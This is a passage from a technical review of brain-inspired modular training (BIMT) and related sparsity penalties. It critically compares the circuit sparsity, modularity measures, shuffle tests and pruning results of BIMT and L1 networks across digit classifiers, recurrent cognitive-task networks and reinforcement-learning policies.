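| Circles | No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 95.4 |
| Straight lines | BIMT | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 | 84.5 |
| Straight lines | L1 + local | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 | 86.5 |
| Straight lines | L1 + swap | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 | 86.9 |
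| Straight lines | L1 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 | 86.1 |
| Straight lines | No penalty | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 | 86.5 |

Nainani concludes that BIMT outperforms the other methods on every measure in both subtasks. BIMT does have the best average in every column, but on straight lines its logit difference is indistinguishable from L1's. Most of the improvement over the unpenalized network also occurs without length weighting, since L1 alone achieves 86% of BIMT's reduction in logit difference on circles and 99% on straight lines.

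BIMT's circle circuit classified 97.04% of the 3s and 8s correctly, compared with 96.08% for the L1 circuit. If this test used 500 images, like the rest of the study, the difference would be about five images, which is within sampling error. Nainani calls the two accuracies comparable and does not report accuracies for the other three networks.

The absolute distances are large. Liu and colleagues train their digit classifiers with a squared-error loss, and Nainani followed their settings. If the target is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, a well-trained network's outputs for a 3 and an 8 are about 1.41 apart. A circuit that gave 0 for every digit would be about 1 away from the full network, closer than any circuit in the table. So although the BIMT and L1 circuits for circles usually give the right digit the highest score, they don't closely reproduce the network's outputs. If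 Nainani used a different loss, the logits could have a different scale in each network, and the distances would be hard to compare without first dividing by that scale.

### Which differences exceed the noise?

The confidence intervals come from drawing 500 images at random, repeating the measurement 50 times and averaging. They reflect only the choice of images, because each method has just one trained network. Retraining from different starting weights could move the results outside these intervals.

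The L1 + swap network should differ from the L1 network only in neuron order and run-to-run noise. Yet on circles, their sparsity differs by 0.0079, six times the sum of their confidence intervals. Taken at face value, the intervals would mean that swapping clearly affects sparsity.

The gap between L1 + swap and L1 is a better yardstick. Negative values in this table mean that L1 did better:

| Measure | Gap between L1 + swap and L1 | BIMT's advantage over L1 | L1 + local's advantage over L1 |
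|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, circles | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
| Logit difference, lines | 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Sparsity, circles | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Sparsity, lines | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Search time, circles (seconds) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Search time, lines (seconds) | 0.82 | 1.54 | −0.40 |

BIMT's advantage in logit difference on circles is 2.8 times the yardstick, but this is not convincing evidence of a real difference. The yardstick is a single gap, which is a poor estimate of noise because two noisy results can happen to fall close together. If BIMT, L1 and L1 + swap differed only through normally distributed noise of equal size, BIMT's gap would be at least 2.8 times the yardstick about one time in five. On straight lines, BIMT's advantage is a sixth of the yardstick.

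The evidence on sparsity is better because the networks form two distinct groups. On each subtask, the two networks with length weighting differ by less than 0.004, and the two with a uniform penalty differ by less than 0.008. The gap between the groups is at least 0.019. Length weighting therefore gave sparser circuits on both subtasks, with or without swaps. However, the two subtasks use the same trained networks, so they aren't independent repetitions.

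The search could also select different neurons for different samples of images. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this in language models by resampling the input data and repeating the search. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their search methods and models differ from Nainani's, so the figure may not carry over. Nainani doesn't report the overlap for any of the five networks, and a circuit's average sparsity can be stable even if its neurons change from sample to sample.

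### Sparser circuits or sparser networks?

The unpenalized network's circuits have the same sparsity, 0.8635, on both subtasks. Nearly all of its weights are nonzero, so this sparsity must come almost entirely from leaving neurons out. The identical figures suggest that k, which the article doesn't state, was the same in both searches. If Nainani used the same k for every network, choosing neurons always leaves 13.65% of the possible connections, and any further sparsity comes from weights that the penalty had already reduced to almost zero.

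On circles, the L1 circuit retains 4.5% of the possible connections, the L1 + local circuit 1.8% and the BIMT circuit 1.4%. That is about 33%, 13% and 10% of the connections among the selected neurons. Length weighting clearly reduced the number of connections, but possibly throughout the network rather than specifically in the circle circuit. Nainani notes that the BIMT network was sparser to begin with. Training the L1 network with a larger λ might give equally sparse circuits, but the study doesn't test how much this would reduce accuracy.

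Using a fixed k could also explain much of the difference in logit distance. Liu and colleagues found 38 neurons with large weights in the first hidden layer of their own BIMT digit classifier. If only a few dozen neurons in a layer matter, keeping the top k can preserve most of the network, whereas the same k discards many important neurons in a dense network. The unpenalized network's score of 8.94 may therefore reflect a k that was too small for it, rather than a circle detector that was unusually hard to find.

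How the discarded neurons are treated also matters, but the article doesn't describe it. Setting their activity to zero would disturb a dense network more than one in which most neurons are already inactive. Replacing it with each neuron's average activity, as Gao and colleagues do in their sparse language models, would reduce the dense network's disadvantage.

A fairer comparison would vary k and plot each circuit's size against the share of the network's performance it recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend judging circuits this way because recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Gao and colleagues similarly find the smallest circuit that reaches each of several target losses. For L1 and BIMT networks of equal accuracy and sparsity, such curves would show whether length weighting separates the circle detector from the rest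 of the network. Searching one network takes about a minute and a half, so running several seeds per method would be practical.

The study also doesn't measure Q, and its evidence that BIMT's circuits are modular is a drawing. Sparse circuits aren't always easy to understand, either. Nainani warns that limiting a network to fewer neurons could make each one respond to several unrelated features. A circuit of ten such neurons might be harder to explain than a circuit of thirty neurons that each have a single role.

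### Time and memory

Circuit searches take only 0.6% less time with BIMT than with L1 on circles and 1.8% less on straight lines, even though the BIMT circuits have about a third as many connections. Nainani attributes the faster searches to BIMT's sparser network, which leaves less to search. But the search tests every neuron, and an ordinary matrix multiplication takes the same time whether or not the weights are zero.

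In another timing test, classifying 500,000 images took 65.77 seconds with the BIMT network and 64.65 with the L1 network, so BIMT was 1.7% slower. Nainani attributes the slowdown to swapping and length weighting, but neither operates after training, and the two networks perform the same arithmetic on each image. BIMT was also slightly faster in the search, which consists largely of the same kind of computation. Differences of one or two percent in either direction are probably measurement noise from the computer.

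The extra computing resources needed for training are much greater. Networks trained with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much graphics-card memory as the others, and training took far longer. Swapping was mainly responsible for both increases, although Nainani had expected the stored coordinates to use the memory and the distance calculations to take the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that the computation for a round of swaps grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the number of neurons BIMT tries to move. They set the last number to 30, so a layer of 100 neurons requires about 3,000 trial swaps per round, or about 600,000 over the 200 rounds in the digit training schedule.

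Most of the computation used for swaps seems unnecessary for finding sparse circuits. Without any swaps, L1 + local achieved 89% of BIMT's gain in sparsity over L1 on circles and 91% on straight lines.

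## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

All the BIMT networks compared so far are feedforward. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues apply the method to recurrent networks, again with plain L1 as a baseline. They observe that networks trained on many tasks often form functional modules, but that these modules, unlike modules in a brain, have no particular location in the network. The modules may also be temporary, since they can reflect correlations in the inputs and vanish when the inputs change. They expect modules whose neurons are also strongly connected to each other to be more useful when the network later learns new tasks.

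### Twenty tasks on a grid

The network has 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid that covers a unit square. At each time step, a hidden neuron's activity depends on the current inputs and on the activity of all the hidden neurons one step earlier. Two rings of 16 inputs encode directions, 20 more inputs identify the task, and one more input drops when it is time to respond. The tasks imitate experiments on rodents and monkeys. One task requires the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and another requires it to respond in the opposite direction. Others involve comparing two stimuli or remembering one during a delay. Many tasks share steps like these, so a network could reuse the same neurons for several tasks.

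With the two-part penalty described earlier, the cost is:

training cost = prediction error + λ (Σ|all weights and biases| + A Σ D|w|)

The second sum covers only the 160,000 connections among the hidden neurons, because the inputs and outputs have no positions. D is the horizontal plus the vertical distance between two neurons. The preprint divides this distance, measured in grid steps, by 20². This is probably a slip, because no connection could then be longer than 0.095, and Liu and colleagues describe connections of length 0.6. Liu, Khona and colleagues divide by 20 in a workshop version, *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*.

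In the main run, A = 1 and λ = 0.00001. The penalty per unit of weight is then λ for a neuron's connection to itself, 1.05λ for a connection to an adjacent neuron, and 2.9λ for a connection between opposite corners. The penalty rises much less with distance than in the formula-fitting networks, where it was 21 times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest.

BIMT left about 100 important neurons, gathered in the middle of the grid. Most connections were short, but a second group of fairly strong ones had lengths of about 0.6. Liu and colleagues think these link different modules. Neurons with the same function formed patches on the grid under BIMT but not under plain L1.

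### Active neurons and wiring length

Liu and colleagues plot prediction error against two measures of sparsity, and BIMT has the better trade-off frontier on both. One measure is the number of active neurons. A neuron counts as active if the variances of its activity within each task add up to more than 0.001 across tasks.

This count doesn't use the coordinates, so BIMT can't do better on it just by rearranging the same neurons. Length weighting may have favored a smaller set of neurons. Two neurons are 0.67 apart on average across the full grid, but only 0.33 apart within a central block of 100, so moving the computation into such a block lowers the length-weighted penalty. A uniform penalty depends only on the total absolute weight, whether 100 neurons share it or 400. An L1 penalty that grouped each neuron's weights and removed whole neurons might give the same benefit without using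 distances, but Liu and colleagues don't include one.

The other measure is wiring length, the total length of all connections with an absolute weight above 0.01. BIMT automatically has an advantage over L1 on this measure because it shortens the wiring during training, while L1 leaves the neurons in random order. Connections between hidden neurons in an L1 network have an average length of 0.67, so the network's wiring length mostly reflects how many connections it has.

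For example, suppose an L1 network has ten groups of ten neurons, with connections only inside the groups. When the neurons are placed at random, the average connection length is 0.67. Moving each group into its own two-by-five block of neighboring positions reduces the average to 0.12, which makes the wiring almost six times shorter without changing any weight or output. BIMT's network could therefore have much shorter wiring than the L1 network even if it were no sparser.

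Counting the active connections would avoid this problem. So would measuring wiring only after finding the best positions for the hidden neurons, as Mengistu and colleagues do for their evolved networks. They can calculate those positions exactly because the inputs and outputs are fixed in place and the hidden neurons can sit anywhere. In the recurrent network, no neuron has a fixed position, so neurons free to sit anywhere would all collapse onto one point. The rearrangement therefore has to keep one neuron at each grid position and search for a good arrangement.

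### Neurons on a line and 84 harder tasks

In the abstract of *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues credit BIMT with "superior performance by optimally balancing task performance and network sparsity", compared with L1 or no penalty. The appendix repeats the comparison with the hidden neurons on a line, both for the same 20 tasks and for a set of 84 harder ones. There they describe the frontiers of BIMT and L1 as similar:

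| Layout | 20 tasks | 84 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | BIMT better than L1 | no result |
| Line | similar | similar |

The evidence that BIMT performs better than L1 therefore comes from one combination of layout and tasks. The advantage disappeared when only the layout changed, so the similar result on the 84 tasks need not be due to their difficulty. BIMT might still beat L1 on those tasks with a grid layout.

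A line may bring BIMT closer to L1 because the penalty varies less between connections. If the line has length 1, like the sides of the grid, the penalty on a connection ranges from λ to about 2λ, compared with a maximum of 2.9λ on the grid. The average is 1.33λ instead of 1.67λ. L1 is the special case of BIMT with A = 0, so tuning both A and λ should do at least as well as L1, apart from noise. A similar frontier therefore means that using distances brought no clear gain in accuracy or sparsity.

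The appendix better supports a more modest claim, that BIMT puts neurons in spatial order without losing accuracy or sparsity, which held in all three settings. BIMT compares better with L1 here than in the feedforward networks, perhaps because the distance penalty is gentler. In those networks, its loss was several times that of L1 on three of the eight tasks. Small losses of accuracy or sparsity could still have gone unnoticed here, since Liu and colleagues compare the frontiers by eye and don't mention repeated training runs.

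A penalty based on distances in an artificial grid also made almost no difference to accuracy in the recurrent networks of Shakiba and colleagues. On one decision task, networks scored 0.628 with this penalty and 0.625 with a penalty that ignored distance. On two other tasks, both kinds of network were near chance, so those results provide little evidence about either penalty.

### The shuffle test

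To test whether functional groups occupy particular places, Liu and colleagues first sort the important neurons into clusters according to the tasks in which their activity varies. They then calculate two scores, both of which should be low if the clusters are compact:

- The fraction of isolated neurons, meaning those with none of their eight neighbors on the grid in the same cluster.
- The average size of the clusters. Shuffling can't change how many neurons a cluster has, so size here must mean how far it spreads across the grid.

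For networks on a line, they replace cluster size with the variance of the neurons' positions within each cluster.

Next, they shuffle the important neurons at random 10,000 times and recalculate both scores each time. If a trained network's score is well below those of its shuffled copies, its layout is unlikely to be due to chance. BIMT networks were far outside the shuffled range on both scores, while L1 networks and networks without a penalty were within it.

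Comparing each network with its own shuffled copies is better than comparing the scores of different networks directly. Suppose 100 important neurons form ten functional clusters of ten. If they fill a block in the middle of the grid in random order, a neuron with eight neighbors is isolated about 45% of the time. If they are scattered over all 400 positions, the figure is about 83%. BIMT gathers its important neurons in the middle, so it would have a lower score even if they were arranged there at random. Shuffling the neurons among the positions they already occupy removes this advantage.

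Permutation symmetry already predicts the result for L1. A test at the 5% level would wrongly find spatial order in about one L1 network in twenty, regardless of the quality of its modules, so the test can't show that L1 networks lack functional groups. Shi and colleagues found that L1 alone produced groups of weights specialized for particular tasks in feedforward networks, and they found similar groups in a small transformer. A recurrent L1 network could well have them too.

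The test does show that position carries information about function in a BIMT network. Someone who knows what one neuron does can make a good guess about its neighbors, which is useful for reading a drawing of the network. The test doesn't show that BIMT's functional groups are more distinct than L1's or more strongly connected internally. Liu and colleagues include strong mutual connections in their definition of anatomical modularity, but both scores measure only location. Measuring the share of connection weight within functional clusters would test this part of the definition, and the comparison would be fair because this measure doesn't depend on position.

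### Rearranging the L1 network

Liu and colleagues don't try rearranging the L1 network's units after training. Doing so, based only on the weights and not the functional clusters, would allow a fairer comparison of wiring length and a more informative shuffle test. If the rearranged network passed the shuffle test, that would mean units in the same functional group were already strongly connected to each other.

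Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, shortened the total wiring of a primate's cortical network by up to 32% by exchanging the positions of its areas. They used simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement so that it doesn't get stuck. An L1 network starts from a random layout instead of an evolved one, so rearranging it may shorten its wiring even more.

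### Clusters without connections

A further difficulty is that functional clusters can form even when the neurons in them cannot affect each other. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which each hidden neuron was connected to itself but to no other hidden neuron. These networks learned the same 20 tasks as well as a fully connected network did, and faster. Clustering their neurons by task variance still produced 12 specialized clusters.

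A self-connection is enough because it can act as a memory. Ignoring the nonlinear function, a neuron with self-connection w and input b updates its activity h by

new h = wh + b

A neuron with w near 0 follows its current input, while one with w = 1 keeps a running total of everything it has received. The trained networks had both kinds. Removing the neurons with low w did no harm, but removing those with high w reduced performance to chance on every task except two that need no memory. So the network can solve the tasks largely by storing inputs and adding them up.

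The clusters appeared because neurons with similar input weights respond to the same tasks. Khona and colleagues found that the weights from the task inputs already followed the families of related tasks. Clusters based on task variance are therefore weak evidence of modules in the wiring, whether the network was trained with L1 or BIMT. The measure can also miss modules, because it considers one neuron at a time. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), on two of these tasks 74% of the neurons specialized in one task when the network used the nonlinear function softplus. With tanh instead, single neurons showed no such division, but combinations of neurons did.

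The spatial patches in the BIMT network are harder to explain by shared inputs alone. Input weights have no length in BIMT's penalty, so placing two neurons with similar inputs close together does not reduce the penalty unless they connect to each other or to the same partners. The patches therefore suggest that BIMT's functional clusters correspond to some structure in the connections between neurons. Rearranging the L1 network would show whether it has the same structure.

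Khona and colleagues built the harder set of 84 tasks to require connections between different neurons. They kept the original 20 and added 24 in which the correct direction depends on how long a delay lasted, and 40 in which the response must drift steadily clockwise or counterclockwise. Networks with only self-connections could not get above 50% accuracy, however many neurons they had. BIMT networks also passed the shuffle test on these tasks, so their spatial order also arises when tasks require communication between neurons.

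### Local and random masks

Khona and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use distance. They placed the neurons on a two-dimensional sheet and allowed connections only between neurons at most d grid steps apart. All other connections among hidden neurons stayed at zero throughout training. This fixed pattern, called a mask, acts like a length-weighted penalty that is zero up to d and infinite beyond it.

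On the 84 tasks, they compared local masks with dense networks and with L1 networks after 10,000 training steps. All the networks below have 2,500 hidden neurons except the small dense one, which has 676. For L1, they counted the weights above a small threshold:

| Network | Accuracy | Nonzero weights among hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Local mask, d = 6 | 0.799 ± 0.007 | 282,000 |
| Local mask, d = 10 | 0.815 ± 0.005 | 792,000 |
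| Dense | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 6,250,000 |
| Small dense | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 457,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 65,100 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 181,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 687,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁷ | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 1,520,000 |

The best L1 network was 0.085 less accurate than the locally masked network with a similar number of connections. But this gap reflects how fast the networks learn as well as how much they can learn. A masked network is sparse from the first step, while an L1 network starts dense and has to learn which connections it doesn't need. Khona and colleagues note that the L1 networks improve more slowly. They don't compare the masked networks with one pruned after training and then retrained, which is the stronger baseline for sparsity but takes at least as much computation as training a dense network.

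Comparing local masks with random masks shows how much geometry matters. A random mask gives each neuron the same number of incoming connections as a local mask but chooses its partners at random. This keeps the sparsity and removes the geometry, as a shuffled-distance control would for a length-weighted penalty. Random masks did almost as well as local ones in most cases. In networks of different sizes with about 4% of the possible connections, local masks were equal or slightly better, and both kinds learned much faster than dense networks. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing a sparse set of connections before training, rather than from choosing nearby partners. The comparison covered only speed and accuracy, so random masks might still produce less distinct modules than local ones.

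Khona and colleagues suspect that the small remaining advantage of local masks arises when each neuron has very few connections, because a random mask can then split the network into separate pieces. They also mixed local and random connections, keeping the total number equal to that of a local mask with d = 8. The proportion of local connections made no significant difference after 1,000 training steps, but the fully local mask was slightly ahead after 2,000.

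## Reinforcement-learning policies with and without distance weighting

Most of the networks so far learned from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy learns by trial and error. It receives a description of the current situation and gives each possible action a probability. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The total reward from one attempt at the task (an episode) is called the return, and it replaces accuracy as the measure of performance.

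Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policies with a length-weighted penalty and with neuron swapping, which they call relocation. They tested the two separately and compared the resulting networks at equal return, which the eight-task BIMT tables don't do. Their earlier preprint, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used a plain L1 penalty and a single task.

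### Moving around a grid

The tasks take place in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In the preprint's task, an agent, a goal and three balls start at random positions on a 4 × 4 grid. At each step, the agent moves left, right, up or down, and each ball moves at random. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The episode ends if the agent hits a ball or after 100 steps, so the average return is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

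The policy has eight inputs, the horizontal (X) and vertical (Y) positions of the goal and each ball relative to the agent, and one output per action. The conference version covers three environments, including two- and three-dimensional grids. Its policies have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, half the width of those in the preprint.

A policy can handle each axis separately when moving toward the goal, because the goal's X position determines whether left or right brings the agent closer, and its Y position does the same for up and down. To avoid balls, though, a module for horizontal movement needs both coordinates of each ball, since a step to the right hits a ball one column to the right only if the ball is also in the agent's row. A policy whose X and Y inputs fed entirely separate modules could not tell whether that step was safe.

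In the preprint, Soligo and colleagues saw separate modules for the two axes in the second and third layers of the trained policies' weights, while the first layer still shared inputs between them. A higher score from one module can still make movement along the other axis less likely, because the policy converts all four output scores into probabilities together, after the last layer of weights.

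### A logarithmic penalty with an offset

The conference version replaces L1 with a logarithmic penalty, which rises steeply for small weights and flattens out for large ones. A simple penalty of this kind is log(1 + |w|). Its slope is 0.99 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.33 at a weight of 2, while L1 has the same slope at both. The logarithmic penalty therefore pushes small weights toward zero without shrinking large ones as much.

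A logarithmic penalty also favors putting weight on few connections. In the earlier example of two hidden neurons with identical activity, log(1 + |w|) gives a total penalty of 0.69 for weights of 1 and 0, and 0.81 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while L1 penalizes both pairs equally. The logarithmic penalty is a stronger baseline than plain L1 because it favors the sparser pair without using neuron positions.

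Each connection's penalty is multiplied by its length minus an offset, d_s = 0.95. The lengths are straight-line distances, from 1 for neurons directly across from each other to √2 for neurons at opposite ends of adjacent layers. (The printed formula adds the neurons' vertical coordinates, but this range requires subtracting them.) With the offset, the multipliers range from 0.05 to about 0.46, so the longest connection's multiplier is more than nine times the shortest's, compared with only 1.41 times without it.

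That ratio overstates the penalty on carrying information sideways through the whole network. With equal weights, a path straight through all three layers of weights has a total factor of 0.15. A path that crosses from one edge to the other in a single layer has a total of 0.56, but one that moves a third of the way in each layer has a total of 0.31, about twice the straight path's total. Under BIMT, moving gradually doesn't lower the total, because its lengths add the sideways and vertical distances. With the formula-fitting settings, a full crossing has almost eight times the total of a straight path, however the crossing is divided among the layers.

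Soligo and colleagues first train the policy with the penalty, then prune every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, and finally fine-tune the remaining weights without a penalty. Fine-tuning lets useful weights recover from shrinkage, so a policy trained with a uniform penalty is close to the stronger baseline of pruning with retraining.

### What the preprint's L1 networks show

The preprint compares drawings of four policies trained with L1, with and without length weighting and relocation. Only the policy trained with both shows clearly separate modules. In another policy trained with both, the four X-coordinate inputs ended up on one side and the four Y-coordinate inputs on the other. The left and right actions were next to each other above the X inputs, and the up and down actions were next to each other above the Y inputs.

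The drawing for L1 with relocation shows what a plain L1 policy looks like after an attempt to lay it out well, because relocation under a uniform penalty only renumbers the neurons. It is close to the post-hoc layout missing from the BIMT experiments. It is still less clear than the drawing of the full method, so length weighting may have produced wiring that is easier to draw. But there is only one drawing per method, so the difference could also come from chance variation between runs, and relocation may not have found the best layout. Liu and colleagues found their own L1 network with swaps reasonably interpretable.

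As the penalty increased, return seems to have fallen in much the same way under L1 as under the length-weighted penalty. Pruning could also remove up to 90% of the parameters from both kinds of policy before return dropped. An unpenalized policy could lose only 10%, and with 90% removed it did no better than choosing actions at random. L1 alone therefore accounts for the resistance to pruning and most of the loss in return.

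The preprint measures Newman modularity, Q, for different strengths of the length-weighted penalty, averaged over ten seeds. Q rose from 0.12 without the penalty to about 0.53 at λ = 0.0014. Two modules were visible when Q was about 0.4 or more. But two groups can't give a Q above 0.5, so the search must have found more than two groups in at least some policies.

Soligo and colleagues noticed this problem. They find groups with the Louvain method, which moves neurons between groups to raise Q, but this subdivided the two visible modules. They suspect the cause is Q's chance term, which includes expected connections between neurons in the same layer, where none can exist. Splitting the neurons in two by a single eigenvector of the weight matrix matched the visible modules better, but it requires knowing the number of modules in advance. For the conference version, they extended Louvain with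 correlation alignment, a measure designed for layered networks.

### Isolation and the adjusted Rand index

The conference version uses two measures of modularity that don't depend on where the neurons are. One of them, isolation, measures how much the modules' connections stay inside them. For example, if the total absolute weight is 9 inside two modules and 1 between them, 90% of the weight stays inside. Without the connections between them, the modules would be completely isolated.

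Isolated modules may not correspond to separate functions. To check this, Soligo and colleagues group the neurons once by their weights and once by their activity, then compare the groupings using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ordinary Rand index is the share of neuron pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both neurons in the same group or by putting them in different groups. Some agreement happens by chance, so the adjusted index subtracts it:

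ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

The maximum here is the number of pairs that each grouping puts together, averaged over the two groupings. An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Suppose grouping six neurons by their weights gives 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, but grouping them by their activity gives 1–2 and 3–4–5–6. The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.67. There are 6 pairs that share a group by weights and 7 that share a group by activity, with 4 pairs in common. By chance, 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs would be in common, and the maximum is 6.5. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

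In this example, moving one neuron reduces the ARI from 1 to 0.32. With two groups of 16, moving one neuron would reduce it only to 0.87. A heavily pruned policy may have few neurons left, so its ARI can vary a lot between runs even if its modules are nearly the same. The formula in the conference version also differs from the standard one above, so the ARI values it reports may not be comparable with those of other studies.

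### Testing length weighting separately

Soligo and colleagues trained policies with penalty strength λ ranging from 0.005 to 0.1 for the length-weighted penalty and from 0.0005 to 0.01 for the uniform one. They then compared sparsity, isolation and ARI among policies with the same return, which avoids having to choose one λ for two differently scaled penalties.

The two ranges are also well matched. Between two wide layers, the average length is about 1.08, so the average factor after subtracting the offset is about 0.13. If the uniform penalty has a factor of 1 for every connection, the penalties at the top of each range are:

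| Penalty | Shortest connection | Average connection | Longest connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| Uniform, λ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All these figures are 20 times smaller at the bottom of each range. The average penalties differ by only about a quarter, so neither method was limited to much weaker penalties than the other.

At equal return, length weighting had three effects:

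| Measure | Effect of length weighting | As the penalty gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | higher | the gain shrinks |
| ARI between weight and activity groups | higher | the gain grows |
| Sparsity | lower, unless neurons relocate | — |

The gain in isolation is some of the best evidence so far that distance weighting adds structural modularity beyond the effect of sparsity. At equal return, the policies with length weighting and no relocation had higher isolation than those with a uniform penalty despite being less sparse, so greater sparsity can't explain the gain. In the eight-task BIMT comparison, however, BIMT's higher Q could have come from having fewer connections.

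Sparsity probably also explains why the gain from length weighting shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose a weak uniform penalty leaves 20% of the weight between modules and length weighting halves it to 10%. A strong uniform penalty might leave only 4%, so halving that would remove only two more percentage points. Length weighting would then be most useful at weak penalties, which also preserve more of the return. A strong uniform penalty could achieve most of the isolation without using distances.

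The match between weights and activity follows the opposite pattern, and sparsity alone doesn't seem to substitute for length weighting here. One possible reason is that a very sparse network, like the chain of neurons described earlier, can often be divided in several almost equally good ways. Under a uniform penalty, the division with the fewest crossing connections may have little to do with what the neurons do, whereas length weighting could favor divisions that follow the task. Another possible reason is that strong penalties leave so few neurons that the ARI becomes erratic, although noise alone probably wouldn't favor length weighting consistently.

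Without a shuffled-distance control, neither result shows whether the geometry was responsible or merely the unequal penalties.

### Why length weighting cost sparsity

In the toy regression of Liu and colleagues, length weighting without swaps gave one of the best pruning frontiers. Here, length weighting without relocation gave fewer zeros than a uniform penalty at the same return. The two earlier explanations for the BIMT result could account for the difference. The uniform penalty here is logarithmic, so it breaks ties, and fine-tuning without a penalty removes the disadvantage of shrunken weights. If ties and shrinkage were the main reasons length weighting looked sparser in the toy regression, its advantage should disappear here. This explanation is only plausible, because the tasks also differ.

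The remaining effect of length weighting is that it favors short connections whether or not they are useful. At the top of the two λ ranges, slightly more than half of all connections, those that span less than about a third of the layer's width, have a lower penalty than under the uniform version. Some of them will survive despite doing little, while useful long connections disappear. The policy may then need several short connections to replace one long one.

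Relocation moves neurons next to the ones they connect to, which shortens the useful connections. It therefore mainly removes a disadvantage that length weighting introduced, rather than adding sparsity beyond what a uniform penalty produces.

### Relocation under a uniform penalty

Relocation alone should have changed only the drawings. The earlier argument for L1 applies to any penalty that treats every weight the same way, including a logarithmic one.

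The pruning rule also preserves the permutation symmetry. It removes weights below 1% of the largest weight in their layer, and renumbering the neurons doesn't change which weights those are. Fine-tuning has no penalty, so it preserves the symmetry too. Isolation depends only on the weights and the neuron groupings, and the ARI depends only on the groupings, so neither uses coordinates. Reordering the inputs and outputs also makes no difference, as long as each keeps its label.

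In reinforcement learning, the policy's behavior generates its training data, so changing the policy normally changes what it learns from next. Relocation avoids this because the relocated policy gives every action the same probability as before. With the same random numbers, it would choose the same actions, receive the same rewards and make the same updates.

The match is unlikely to last in practice. Rounding differences slightly alter the action probabilities, and eventually the two agents will choose different actions in the same situation. From then on they train on different data, so only averages over many seeds should agree.

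As in Nainani's comparison, the gap between the uniform-penalty networks with and without relocation is a useful measure of noise. A gain in isolation or ARI from length weighting is convincing only if it is clearly larger than that gap.

### What the modules cost in return

At the penalty strengths where modules emerged, the policies had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than without a penalty, and their return was 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% lower in the three environments. A policy with eight inputs, four outputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons would keep about 50 to 160 of its 1,476 weights and biases.

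These losses come from the whole method, including the sparsity. The preprint's curves for L1 and the length-weighted penalty are similar, which suggests that distance weighting was not the main cause. Separating the axes could still hurt performance, since avoiding a ball requires both of its coordinates. If the penalty removes some of the shared connections in the first layer, the policy will predict collisions less accurately, even if many neurons remain.

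The losses in the preprint were larger. Its results at different strengths of the length-weighted L1 penalty were:

| λ | Modules | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | visible in some seeds | 13.7% lower |
| 0.0014 | average Q of about 0.53; visible in every seed above this strength | about 20.6% lower |
| 0.0016 to 0.0026 | Q levels off | levels off |
| 0.0028 | — | begins to collapse |

The logarithmic penalty and the final stage of unpenalized training may explain the smaller losses in the conference version, since both reduce shrinkage. But the policies also became narrower, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate this effect.

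In the preprint, return began to collapse at a λ only twice the value at which modules became consistent. Return also collapsed at high λ in the conference version. Reinforcement learning probably makes this worse. If the penalty pushes the weights close to zero, the policy chooses actions almost at random, reaches the goal less often and receives fewer rewards to learn from, so there is less pressure for useful weights to grow back. In supervised learning, every example still provides a correct answer, however badly the network performs. The usable range of λ may therefore have to be found separately for each task.

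The extra training time was modest, at 17% in the conference version and 23% in the preprint. Most of the increase in the preprint came from calculating the length-weighted penalty, whereas in Nainani's digit classifiers swaps took the most extra time. Swaps probably added less time here partly because the policies are small. The swap step tests the ten most strongly connected neurons in each layer of 64, compared with 30 neurons per layer in the BIMT digit classifiers.

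### Switching off a module

A separate test of a module's function is to disable it and observe what the agent can no longer do. In the preprint, Soligo and colleagues did this for a policy trained with length weighting and relocation by setting all the weights and biases in one module to −5. They then ran 1,000 episodes:

| Policy | Horizontal moves | Vertical moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 48% | 0.688 |
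| Horizontal module disabled | 0 | 100% | 0.151 |
| Vertical module disabled | 100% | 0 | 0.176 |

The disappearance of two actions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grouping covers the whole network and so each module presumably includes the output neurons for its own actions. Setting those neurons' biases to −5 would make the actions very unlikely regardless of what the module's hidden neurons did.

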